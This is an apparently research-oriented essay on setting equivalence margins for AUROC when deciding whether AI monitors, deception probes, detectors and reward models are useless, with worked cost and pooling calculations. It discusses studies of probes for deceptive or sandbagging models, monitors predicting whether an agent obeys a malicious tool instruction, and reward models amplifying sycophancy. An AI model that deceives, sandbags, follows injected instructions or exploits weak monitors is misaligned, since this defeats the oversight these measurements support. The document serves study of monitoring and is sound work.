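In some settings, no detection rate makes a monitor useful. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) studied fraud detection for AI agents that make payments. The median payment was $0.007, and one human review cost 143 times as much. If catching a fraud saves no more than the payment itself, reviewing a typical payment loses money even when the monitor is never wrong.

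### What break-even means for the AUROC

The example limits the detection rate to 5% at a 1% false positive rate. Converting this to a limit on AUROC requires an assumption about the shape of the ROC curve.

Under the equal-variance Gaussian model, detecting 5% of bad outputs at 1% false positives requires a d′ of 0.68, or an AUROC of about 0.685. Suppose instead that 4% of the bad outputs score above every harmless one and the rest have the same score distribution as the harmless ones. This monitor also detects about 5% at 1% false positives, but its AUROC is 0.52. No monitor with a concave ROC curve can reach 5% detection at 1% false positives with an AUROC below 0.52.

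The same operational requirement gives a margin of ±0.185 on AUROC if the scores are Gaussian and ±0.02 if a few bad outputs stand out. The conventional ±0.05 is stricter than necessary in the first case and too loose in the second.

The deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) span this range. The researchers trained a standard probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its mean AUROC was 0.689, almost exactly the Gaussian break-even. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, its AUROC was 0.518. If that were the true value, the probe would be below break-even at 1% false positives for any concave curve. A probe trained with prompts about concealment reached 0.657 on the same dataset, although the researchers chose it because it did best there. The Gaussian model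 predicts 4% detection for this probe, just below break-even, but a concave curve allows up to 32%, so the AUROC alone can't establish that the probe is useless.

Here too, testing the detection rate directly takes less data than testing AUROC. The claim that a monitor detects less than 5% of bad outputs needs only the upper of the two one-sided tests, because a monitor that catches fewer than chance is no more useful as it stands. Once the threshold is set, 124 bad outputs are enough. The claim succeeds if the monitor flags at most two of them, and a monitor at chance has an 87% probability of passing. An equivalence test on AUROC at ±0.02 needs about 3,600 outputs per class to give such a monitor an 80% probability of passing.

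### Strict thresholds and the minimum catch

The 1% false-positive rate was a choice, and an operator could pick a stricter threshold. In the Gaussian model, raising the threshold increases t/f without limit for any d′ above 0, so every Gaussian classifier with an AUROC above 0.5 beats the break-even ratio at some threshold. If that were enough to make a classifier useful, only one with exactly zero separability would be useless, and no finite sample can show that separability is exactly zero.

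These thresholds are often too extreme to be practical. With an AUROC of 0.55, the ratio reaches 5 at a false-positive rate of about one in 10¹⁹. With an AUROC of 0.60, it reaches 5 at a false-positive rate of about four in a million, where the monitor detects 21 of every million bad outputs. Since only one output in 1,000 is bad, the monitor would catch one bad output in nearly 50 million outputs.

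The next table shows each monitor's net benefit, measured in reviews, at its best threshold. That threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve equals the break-even ratio (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011, *Decision curve analysis revisited*). The calculations use the base rate and the value of a catch from the worked example, and set the cost of running the monitor to zero. A perfect monitor would have a net benefit worth 200,000 reviews per million outputs.

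| Shape of the scores | AUROC | Best false-positive rate | Detection there | Net gain per million outputs, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.60 | 0.00015% | 0.0008% | 0.1 |
| Gaussian | 0.65 | 0.06% | 0.4% | 110 |
| Gaussian | 0.70 | 0.55% | 3.6% | 1,700 |
| 4% of bad outputs stand out | 0.52 | 0% | 4% | 8,000 |

The monitor in the last row only breaks even at 1% false positives, but at a stricter threshold its net benefit is far higher than that of a Gaussian monitor with an AUROC of 0.70. A study that measures one threshold can therefore show only that a monitor is useless at that threshold, not that it is useless in general.

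Including the running cost deals with the negligible gains. The monitor pays for itself when

t > (break-even ratio) × f + K / (p·B)

The last term is the minimum catch, the share of bad outputs the monitor must detect to be worth running even if it never raises a false alarm. If running the monitor on 500 outputs costs as much as one review, the minimum catch in the worked example is 1%. A Gaussian monitor then needs an AUROC of about 0.705 to be worth running at its best threshold. If a monitor instead ranks a few bad outputs above every good one and the rest at chance, an AUROC just above 0.505 is enough.

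A researcher can check this condition at every false-positive rate up to 1% with two measurements, because lowering the threshold never reduces detection. If the monitor detects less than 1% of bad outputs at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and less than 3.5% at 1%, it is below the line everywhere in between. The stronger claim requires more data. The test set needs roughly 2,000 bad outputs for a monitor at chance to have an 80% probability of passing the stricter of the two tests.

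Running costs differ widely between kinds of monitor. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates the cost of a language-model monitor from the tokens it reads and writes, at prices that vary about tenfold between tiers of model. A probe costs almost nothing per output, because it uses activations that the monitored model has already computed, but it does have set-up costs. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) sets out the costs and savings for a probe that stops AI agents early when they are going to fail. Collecting and replaying labelled runs has a fixed cost, and each later run saves a little computation but adds some overhead. If the overhead is at least as large as the saving, the probe never recovers its set-up cost.

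### How many alarms can the operator handle?

Even a monitor with a good ratio can raise more alarms than its operator has time to review. The acceptable false-positive rate depends on how many decisions the monitor makes and how many alarms the operator can handle. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, calculates this for detectors of cyberattacks on industrial plants. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 1% means about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% means about three. Blakely chose 0.1% before seeing any results, and notes that each site decides how many alarms its control room will tolerate.

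The conversion works only if the rate and the number of decisions refer to the same unit. One of Blakely's detectors scored whole windows of readings, producing about one score for every 20 from the other detectors, so it raised fewer alarms at the same false-positive rate. With AI agents, one task can give a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm.

Suppose an AI developer screens a million outputs a day and has staff to review 200 of them. The false-positive rate then can't exceed about 0.02%. At that rate, the break-even detection rate in the worked example is 0.1%, or one catch a day, and a Gaussian monitor reaches it with an AUROC of about 0.625. If the operator instead requires a detection rate of at least 1%, a Gaussian monitor needs an AUROC of about 0.81. So a low limit on false positives can make the margin on AUROC either narrower or wider, depending on whether the operator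 cares about a monitor that finds one bad output in a thousand.

The formula also assumes that the hundredth review costs as much and works as well as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who tires as an AI agent's guard escalates more actions. The paper simulates this fatigue rather than measuring it in people, but if real reviewers also miss more as they tire, extra false alarms make true alarms less useful. An alarm budget is a crude way to allow for this.

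### Useless compared with what?

So far the alternative to the monitor has been no monitoring at all. Other alternatives lead to different margins.

**No monitoring.** This has a net benefit of zero, and the monitor has to beat the break-even ratio.

Reviewing outputs at random catches bad outputs at the same rate as it flags harmless ones, so t = f. In the worked example this loses money, because each review costs 1 and returns 0.2 on average. Even a monitor with twice the detection rate of a random audit does worse than no monitoring.

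Sometimes, though, a regulator or the developer's own policy requires the reviews anyway. Suppose staff must review 10,000 of every million outputs. If they pick the outputs at random, they will find about 10 of the 1,000 bad ones. If they use a Gaussian monitor with an AUROC of 0.55 to pick them, they will find 16. The six extra catches are worth about 1,200 reviews and require nothing beyond running the monitor. The monitor is therefore useful to an operator who must do the reviews, even though it would be useless to one who could skip them. This makes the margin much narrower when the comparison is with random auditing, because the detection rate may exceed the false-positive rate by no more than the minimum catch.

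Srivastava and Paul use this baseline for their fraud detectors. The detectors flagged 6.5% of legitimate sessions, and the paper counts eight of the 20 kinds of fraud as detected no better than chance because they were flagged no more often than that. With about 30 sessions of each kind, either verdict could be wrong. One of the 12 kinds counted as better than chance had four of 37 sessions flagged, and random flagging at 6.5% would do at least that well about one time in five. Among the other eight, sellers who overcharge were caught in one of 36 sessions, so the true rate could be as high as 12.5%, nearly double the random rate. But if the break-even ratio were 5, a useful detector would have to catch 32%. One in 36 is easily enough to rule that out, so a margin derived from use can be wide enough for a small study.

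A new monitor should be judged by what it adds to the monitors already in place. If it raises detection by Δt and false positives by Δf, Δt/Δf has to exceed the break-even ratio. A monitor with a high AUROC can add nothing if it catches only what the existing one already catches. A monitor that adds no catches can still be worth having if it is cheaper.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe such a case from Google DeepMind, where they built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes had error rates comparable to those of prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined the two, using the language model only for requests on which the probe's score was inconclusive. This combination called the language model on about 8% of requests and had a lower error rate than either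 classifier alone, though with wide error bars. A probe in this role must settle the easy cases safely, and its detection rate alone doesn't show whether it can.

### Not good enough to deploy, or good for nothing?

Studies of monitors often set a minimum standard for deployment. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* required at least 80% detection, and two monitors with AUROCs above 0.93 fell short at false-positive budgets of both 5% and 10%. At 10%, they detected 74% and 78%. Both monitors combined a model's activations with features of the visible text. One recognised high-stakes requests, and the other predicted whether a model would refuse a request.

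Neither is close to useless. On requests it hadn't seen in training, the refusal monitor detected 71% at the 5% budget, with an actual false-positive rate of 2.1%. Its detection rate was therefore 34 times its false-positive rate, about seven times the break-even ratio in the worked example. A monitor that used only the visible text detected 62%, so adding activations raised detection by 8.3 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 11.7). It also lowered the false-positive rate from 3.3% to 2.1%. Improving both rates is worthwhile however one weighs misses against false alarms, provided the added overhead is small. In a separate test on another model, capturing activations caused no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time.

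*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* states that 80% is "not a universal optimum", and it claims no net benefit because it didn't measure the cost of reviews. Failure to reach 80% supports the claim "we wouldn't deploy this yet". The equivalence margin belongs at break-even, because the claim "this detects nothing of use" requires the upper confidence limit on detection to fall below that point. Monitors between break-even and 80% might be worth improving or combining with others.

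Another test in the same study comes close to showing uselessness, at least at the worked example's costs. An AI agent had read a tool result containing a malicious instruction, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. At a threshold meant for 10% false alarms, the monitor based on activations detected 20 of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt and raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with a safe one. The ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate is 2.8, with a 90% interval from about 1.8 to 4.5 if the two rates are treated as independent. The whole interval is below the break-even ratio of 5, so at this threshold the monitor would do more harm than good despite detecting about half of the unsafe cases. Adding the activations to the text-based monitor changed none of its decisions on the unsafe cases. Each case combined ten attempts by the agent, so these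 rates don't carry over to single runs.

A low detection rate can be as misleading as a high one. On telemetry from a real plant, the best classical detector in Blakely's study flagged only 6% of the readings disturbed by an artificial oscillation in the coolant flow, but that was about 60 times its false-positive limit of 0.1%.

Blakely set no minimum detection rate, on the grounds that any line between adequate and inadequate would have been chosen after seeing the numbers. But a researcher can write down a break-even line beforehand, because it depends only on costs and the base rate. Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner (2007), in *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers*, similarly recommend that early studies of screening tests test whether sensitivity and specificity reach the lowest values that would justify the next stage of development, with explicit assumptions about prevalence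 and the costs of errors.

### When the costs and base rates are unknown

Nobody knows these quantities for the harms that matter most. An AI developer may never have seen its model attempt sabotage, and can only guess whether this would happen once in a thousand outputs or once in a billion. Test sets don't reveal the prevalence, because researchers usually choose the share of bad examples. Rousson and Zumbrunn point out that in medical studies built this way, the prevalence has to come from another source. The value of a catch may also vary, since the first proof that a model is sabotaging its users' work is probably worth far more than the tenth. In *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers*, Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that the method, which they use to calculate target accuracies for biomarkers, relies on some uniformity of costs and benefits.

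Vickers and colleagues answer the medical version of the objection by arguing that if nobody can say what probability of disease would justify treatment, nobody can use the test to make a decision, so there is no point in evaluating it. The same applies to a monitor, since anyone who sets a threshold and hires reviewers has already judged how many false alarms a catch is worth. Vickers and colleagues advise agreeing on a reasonable range of threshold probabilities and checking whether the conclusion holds throughout that range.

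The next table does this for the break-even detection rate at 1% false positives, ignoring running costs.

| Base rate | Catch worth 20 reviews | Catch worth 200 reviews | Catch worth 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | No rate is enough | 50% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | No rate is enough | No rate is enough | 50% |

The values repeat along the diagonals because, for rare harms, the break-even ratio depends only on the base rate multiplied by the value of a catch, so a researcher needs to bound only that product. Where the table shows less than 1%, even a random review is worth more than it costs, so the monitor should be compared with random auditing rather than with no monitoring. The same applies if someone assigns an enormous value to preventing a catastrophe, because the break-even ratio then drops below 1. The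 margin in that case shrinks to whatever the minimum catch allows.

A range of costs is sometimes enough to reach a conclusion. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared a single language model with a team of them at finding defects in financial memos. The team caught more defects but raised more false alarms. With one defect in 50 items, the team never had the lowest expected cost at any of the tested cost ratios, which ranged from a miss costing the same as a false alarm to costing 200 times as much. The cost ratio at which the team would overtake the single model was much less certain, with an interval from 10 to 134 for one of the models tested.

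A study claiming that a monitor is useless can report the highest ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate consistent with its data, and let readers decide how many reviews a catch is worth. Suppose that, at a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor flags seven of 500 bad outputs. The detection rate is 1.4%, with an upper 95% limit of about 2.6%, so the ratio is at most about 2.6. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is bad, the monitor is useless at that threshold to anyone who values a catch at less than about 380 reviews. If 1 in 10,000 is bad, the figure is about 3,800.

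## What margin is needed when weak scores are pooled or used as a reward?

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.55 is close to useless on a single output if its scores follow the Gaussian model. But an operator may have hundreds of outputs from the same source, and a developer may use a reward model to select from or train on many thousands of outputs. Small differences add up, so a margin that is reasonable for one output can be far too wide in both cases.

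### Pooling scores from one source

Suppose a social media company wants to know whether a language model is running an account. A detector scores each post, and the company averages the scores of n posts. Averaging doesn't change the distance between the two classes' mean scores. If the scores are independent, it divides their standard deviation by √n, so the separation grows by the same factor:

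d′ₙ = √n × d′

A detector with an AUROC of 0.55 on single posts has a d′ of 0.178. Pooling its scores over 100 posts from an account raises d′ to 1.78 and the AUROC to about 0.90. The pooled AUROC stays at or below 0.55 only if d′ on each post is at most 0.0178, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.505. A margin of ±0.05 for accounts therefore requires a margin of ±0.005 for single posts.

| AUROC on one output | Pooled over 10 | Pooled over 100 | Pooled over 1,000 |
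|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.516 | 0.550 | 0.654 |
| 0.51 | 0.532 | 0.599 | 0.786 |
| 0.52 | 0.563 | 0.692 | 0.944 |
| 0.55 | 0.654 | 0.896 | Above 0.999 |

These numbers hold only if every post from a machine-run account is machine-written. If just a tenth of them are, the difference between the accounts' mean scores is a tenth as large, and pooling 100 posts only brings the AUROC back to 0.55.

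The table can also understate the effect of pooling. In the earlier example of a monitor with an AUROC of 0.52, 4% of the bad outputs scored above every harmless one. Averaging dilutes this signal, so an operator would do better to use the highest score. Among 100 bad outputs, the chance that at least one scores above every harmless output is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 98%, so the pooled AUROC is 0.99 rather than 0.69. For a monitor of this kind, keeping the pooled AUROC over 100 outputs to at most 0.55 requires an AUROC of at most about 0.5005 on each output, a margin ten times narrower than the Gaussian one.

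*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the total variation distance between human and machine text is δ for one sample, the number of independent samples needed for an AUROC of A is of the order of (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − A)), whatever the shape of the scores. The paper was a response to Sadasivan and colleagues, whose limit on the AUROC applies to one sample at a time and seemed to make detection impossible when δ is small.

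1. Take the set of texts on which the two distributions differ most. A machine-written sample falls in it with a probability δ higher than a human-written one.
2. Count how many of the n samples fall in that set, and flag the source if the count is above the midpoint between the two expected counts.
3. By a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, each of the two kinds of error has a probability of at most exp(−nδ²/2). The detection rate therefore exceeds the false-positive rate by at least 1 − 2 exp(−nδ²/2).
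4. Convert this gap into an AUROC.

In the last step of their proof, Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the best detector always reaches Sadasivan and colleagues' upper limit on AUROC. Some pairs of distributions fall short of it. For two Gaussian classes with a distance of 0.10, for example, the best AUROC is 0.571 and the limit is 0.595. The triangle argument used earlier can replace this step, because the best detector's ROC curve is always concave, and the theorem keeps its form. Then (2/δ²) × ln(1/(1 − A)) samples are enough to reach an AUROC of A when the distance is δ. For a distance of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.90, that is about 460 samples. Gaussian scores would need only 52. The theorem's figure is higher because it also covers less favourable distributions.

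The paper also reports an experiment in which a simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two texts from the same source. The √n rule predicts only 0.81. The researchers trained the two-text detector separately, so it may have learned features that the one-text detector missed. The result is therefore weak evidence of how quickly pooling improves AUROC.

### Correlated scores

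Posts from one account share a topic, a style and often a purpose, so their scores tend to be high or low together. If any two scores from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of one score. The rule becomes

d′ₙ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If the scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the pooled AUROC over 100 posts is only about 0.65, compared with 0.90 for independent scores, because the 100 posts are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Adding more posts hardly helps, since any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/ρ = 10 independent posts, which limits the pooled AUROC to 0.654. With this correlation, the margin on each post in a pool of 100 can be ±0.017 instead of ±0.005.

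Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem covers samples that fall into independent groups, such as the topics of a long text, with dependence only within a group. The number of samples needed grows with group size and the strength of the dependence. If all the samples form one group and the dependence is strong compared with δ, no number of samples satisfies the theorem's condition, which agrees with the ceiling in the Gaussian formula.

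A researcher who doesn't know the correlation can assume it is zero. Unless the correlation is negative, this gives the narrowest margin for averaged scores, which makes a false claim of chance performance less likely but requires a larger study.

### The margin belongs to the unit of decision

The margin needs to apply to the unit a decision acts on, such as a post when a company deletes single posts or an account when it bans accounts. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a model could pool everything the model has written. Likewise, if a model can look for signs of a test throughout a long transcript, the margin should apply to the whole transcript rather than to each message.

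In membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data, results depend heavily on the unit tested. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024), the AUROC for single paragraphs was between 0.51 and 0.53 on three datasets with the open model Pythia 6.9B, so the attack would have counted as equivalent to chance under a margin of ±0.05. Pooling the paragraphs of long documents, which averaged about 15,000 tokens, gave an AUROC of 0.75. Under the √n rule, an increase from 0.53 to 0.75 takes about 80 independent scores. Pooling documents into collections helped more slowly, with results barely above chance for a few dozen documents and much better only for 500 or more.

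*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) makes a similar comparison for OLMo 2, a language model with public training data. Even with an exact counterfactual, the attack detected only 3.8% of the documents that appeared once in training, at a 1% false-positive rate. Pooling the same scores across 13 matched pairs of documents was enough to identify a collection with 80% power. The attack therefore provides almost no evidence that a company trained on one particular article, but it may provide good evidence for a publisher with a few dozen articles.

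Testing the pooled score directly is usually better than converting its margin into one for single outputs. At a margin of ±0.05, the test needs about 570 accounts per class instead of the 570 outputs given earlier. With 100 posts per account, that is about 57,000 posts per class, as many as a test on single posts needs at ±0.005. So the direct test needs no more data when the scores are independent, and the researcher doesn't have to guess the scores' correlation or the shape of their distribution. The test must use the pooling method that an operator would choose, since an average can hide a signal that the highest score would reveal.

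### Pairwise accuracy

Developers use reward models to compare responses to the same prompt, so researchers usually evaluate them by pairwise accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the right order. If each pair consists of one independently drawn response from each class, and there are no ties, pairwise accuracy is the AUROC among responses to the same prompt.

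An AUROC calculated over all prompts together can be much closer to chance than one calculated within each prompt. Suppose the rewards for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the favoured class scores 1 higher on average. The pairwise accuracy for responses to the same prompt is then 76%. If the average reward also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, the AUROC for responses to different prompts is 0.59. Best-of-n selection and most training methods compare responses to the same prompt, so the margin should apply to the within-prompt figure.

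Razin and colleagues define accuracy so that, unlike in the AUROC, a tie counts as an error when one response is truly better. A reward model that gives every response the same score therefore has an accuracy of 0, even though its scores do not separate better responses from worse ones.

### Choosing the best of n responses

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. Suppose a model uses bullet points in half of its responses, and the reward model ranks them above other responses with an AUROC of 0.55. If the model writes two responses, there is a 50% chance that exactly one has bullet points, and in those cases the reward model picks it 55% of the time. Selection therefore raises the share of bulleted responses from 50% to only 52.5%.

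With more candidates, the winner tends to have a higher reward, and the favoured class is more common among high-reward responses. In the Gaussian model, the log-odds that a response belongs to the favoured class (the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities) equal d′ times the distance of its reward above the midpoint between the class means. The best of 16 responses lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the midpoint on average. With d′ = 0.178, the log-odds at that point are 0.178 × 1.77 = 0.31, which gives the favoured class a share of about 58%.

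| Candidates | Favoured share, AUROC 0.51 | Favoured share, AUROC 0.55 | Highest AUROC that keeps the share at or below 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.5% | 52.5% | 0.600 |
| 4 | 51% | 55% | 0.555 |
| 16 | 52% | 58% | 0.532 |
| 64 | 52% | 60% | 0.524 |

A developer who considers a shift from 50% to 55% harmless could therefore accept a margin of about ±0.03 when selecting the best of 16 responses. But this margin also depends on how the scores are distributed. At an AUROC of 0.55, the best of 16 comes from the favoured class 77% of the time if 10% of that class scores above everything else, but only 53% of the time if 10% of the other class scores below everything else. The second figure is lower because responses at the bottom would rarely be selected anyway.

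A theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains the difference. Best-of-n selection weights each response by its reward quantile (the share of responses that score no higher) raised to the power n − 1. With 16 candidates, a response at the median has a weight of 0.5¹⁵, or about 0.00003, so selection depends almost entirely on responses near the top of the reward range.

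### Training with a penalty

Reward models have a stronger effect when developers train a model towards high rewards. The usual objective includes a penalty for departing from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. We can derive the effect on the two classes in four steps.

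1. The best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Shapira and colleagues give the same formula but write β for the inverse of the penalty strength.
2. The odds of the favoured class are therefore multiplied by the ratio of the two classes' average values of exp(r/β).
3. If the rewards in each class are normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(r/β) is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)).
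4. With equal variances, the second term cancels. The log-odds shift by (μ₁ − μ₀)/β, the mean reward gap divided by the penalty strength.

With unit variance, the mean reward gap is d′, which is 0.178 at an AUROC of 0.55. If β is 0.1, this gap shifts the log-odds by 0.178/0.1 = 1.78 and raises the favoured class's share from 50% to 86%. Keeping that share below 55% at the same β requires a gap of less than 0.02, or an AUROC below about 0.506.

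| Penalty strength β | Favoured share, AUROC 0.51 | Favoured share, AUROC 0.55 | Highest AUROC that keeps the share at or below 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 54% | 0.556 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 86% | 0.506 |
| 0.01 | 97% | Above 99.9% | 0.5006 |

Unit variance is a reasonable starting point because some training algorithms standardise the rewards. For example, GRPO, a common algorithm described in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), samples several responses to each question, subtracts the mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

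The other idealisations are harder to defend. With Gaussian rewards and a β of 0.1, full optimisation would raise the average reward within each class by ten standard deviations. Responses that good may not exist, and a real training run would be unlikely to find them. A developer can instead use the increase in reward that training actually achieves. If the average reward rises by k of the original standard deviations, and training follows the path of the ideal solutions, the log-odds shift by about k × d′. The best-of-16 result fits this rule with a k of 1.77. For a k of 2, an AUROC of 0.55 moves an even mix to 59%, and the margin for a 55% limit is about ±0.028. For a k of 5, the mix moves to 71% and the margin shrinks to ±0.011.

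An even mix also matters less for safety than a mix in which harmful responses are rare. If a harmful type of response starts at 1%, the same shift of 1.78 raises it to 5.6%. The increase is only 4.6 percentage points, but users would see the harmful behaviour more than five times as often. The acceptable shift has to be based on the starting share and the harm, as the break-even detection rate was for monitors.

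### Why the size of the reward gap matters

AUROC depends only on how responses rank, but training also uses the size of the differences. If a reward model always gives one class exactly 0.001 more than the other, its AUROC is 1. But training on the raw rewards with a β of 0.1 shifts the log-odds by only 0.01, so an even mix of the two classes hardly changes. Razin and colleagues prove that, however accurate a reward model is, the model being trained improves very slowly if its likely responses all receive nearly the same reward.

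The opposite error, treating a score as harmless because its AUROC is at chance, is more dangerous. Suppose 2% of the responses in one class score about five standard deviations above the other class's mean, and the remaining 98% score 0.036 standard deviations below it. The AUROC is exactly 0.5. Even with a β of 1, which permits little change, the ideal solution raises the first class's share of an even mix to about 80%. Shapira and colleagues show that a few responses with extremely high rewards can also reverse the direction of the shift. The sign of the mean reward gap predicts that direction reliably only while optimisation is weak.

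A margin for a reward model makes more sense on the reward scale. For equal-variance Gaussian rewards and a 55% limit, the mean gap has to stay below 0.2β. With a β of 0.1 and unit variance, the test needs about 43,000 responses per class to give a reward model with no gap an 80% chance of passing. If the tails of the reward distributions may differ, the researcher can compare the two classes' averages of exp(r/β) directly, although a few extreme rewards will dominate the estimate. Another option is to run best-of-n selection and count how often each class wins.

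An average over prompts can also hide opposite preferences on different prompts. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they applied best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others.

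Such opposite effects don't cancel if the behaviour is rare. Suppose half of the prompts shift the log-odds by +1.78 and the other half by −1.78, so that the reward model is neutral on average. A behaviour that starts at 1% on all prompts rises to 5.6% on the first half and falls to 0.2% on the second, so its overall share nearly triples, to 2.9%.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that reward models commonly give different scores to equally good responses. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah both won titles at Wimbledon 2019, but when the prompt asked for a winner there, one popular reward model scored them −1.3 and −19.3. It gave a player who hadn't won −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score. Most benchmarks miss this problem because one response in each comparison is supposed to be better. The paper proposes a separate measure, specificity,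 which is the probability that two equally good responses get rewards within a tolerance of each other. The tolerance works like an equivalence margin on the reward scale.

They also tested training with a reward that combined instruction following with an irrelevant feature of style. The trained models overdid the style and got worse at following instructions. Grouping the rewards into a few discrete levels, which removed small differences before training, largely prevented this. Developers may find it easier to remove small gaps than to prove that they are harmless.

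### A reward model trained on noise

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how much a reward model can degrade before the damage shows in its pairwise accuracy. Wu took a public dataset of 160,800 response pairs in which people had marked the better response, and swapped the labels in up to half of the pairs. The main tests used a reward model with 86 million parameters, and one with 2 billion gave a similar pattern.

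Swapping 10% of the labels reduced pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a change that would pass an equivalence test with a margin of a few points. But the reward gaps between better and worse responses shrank. The average change, divided by the standard deviation of the changes across test pairs, was 0.36. Wu calls this a medium effect, although it is about halfway between the conventional values for small (0.2) and medium (0.5). Uniform shrinkage would be harmless if the training algorithm standardised the rewards. More worryingly, the ranking reversed on 11% of the test pairs, though some reversals would probably occur between any two training runs.

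With half of the labels swapped, the training data contained no information about which response was better, and pairwise accuracy fell to chance. When the reward model trained on this data was used to pick the best of up to 64 responses, its own scores kept rising, but the undamaged reward model's scores did not improve. The damaged model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length, so it still tended to give longer responses higher scores.

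If the same correlation holds among responses to one prompt and the variables are roughly normal, the longer of two responses would get the higher reward about 63% of the time. The highest-reward response of 16 would be longer than the median response 78% of the time. Wu also found that the noise-trained model's scores were close together, so training on the raw rewards might have little effect, but an algorithm that standardises rewards would remove that protection.

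"At chance" is a claim about one contrast, such as better against worse responses, and a reward model that meets it can still strongly favour one side of a different contrast. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* gives an example where the second contrast was useful. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached an AUROC of only 0.645 when telling its own answers to school maths problems from those of a much smaller model, with 100 answers from each. The researchers then trained the small model, using the judge's score for how likely an answer was to be its own as the reward. The small model's accuracy on new problems rose from 55.7% to 68.8%. The judge's scores separated right answers from wrong ones much better than they separated the two models. In one training run, where the small model had given both right and wrong answers to a question, the right ones received the higher reward 83%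 of the time.

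## Where does chance lie, and which classifiers must fall within the margin?

Using a margin of 0.5 ± 0.05 means assuming that a classifier with no information would score 0.5 and treating scores below chance like scores above it. Either choice can be wrong. The test covers only the classifier that the researcher ran, but the conclusion is often about a whole set of classifiers, or any classifier that someone might build.

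### Scores below chance

Reversing the scores turns an AUROC of 0.37 into 0.63, so an AUROC of 0.37 is evidence that the scores separate the two classes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites two such results for probes meant to detect deception. In one study, the AUROC on unfamiliar data averaged 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning that never optimised against the probe. In another, it was 0.374 for models prompted to deceive.

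The average AUROC was 0.376, with a standard deviation of 0.261. If that standard deviation describes the spread between the four models, their typical distance from 0.5 was about 0.26, roughly twice the average's distance of 0.124. Applying the margin to an average AUROC is unsafe, since two models at 0.2 and 0.8 average exactly 0.5.

If the truth were missing from the model's activations, the probe should score about 0.5, so this wouldn't explain a below-chance score. Jayabahu offers an explanation other than the model learning to hide the truth, and demonstrates it with a game. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to a user who claims to be an ally and reverse for a rival.

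On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the task prescribes, so training data from those trials alone can't show which of the two a probe tracks. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer ranks the trials in the wrong order for truth. Its AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1 on these trials.

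| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC for truth on rival trials, probe trained on ally trials | Same, probe trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded but gave rivals a constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The bit was recoverable in all three models, so a below-chance score doesn't show that the truth is missing from a model. The comparison is limited, though, because probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, including rival trials labelled with the truth. These probes may also only be detecting a copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the two earlier failures.

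### When an upper limit is enough

A one-sided margin has no lower limit and supports only the claim that the AUROC is below, say, 0.55. A classifier exactly at chance then needs about 410 outputs per class for an 80% probability of passing, compared with about 570 when both limits apply. This reduction is modest, so the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided margin should depend on the claim being made.

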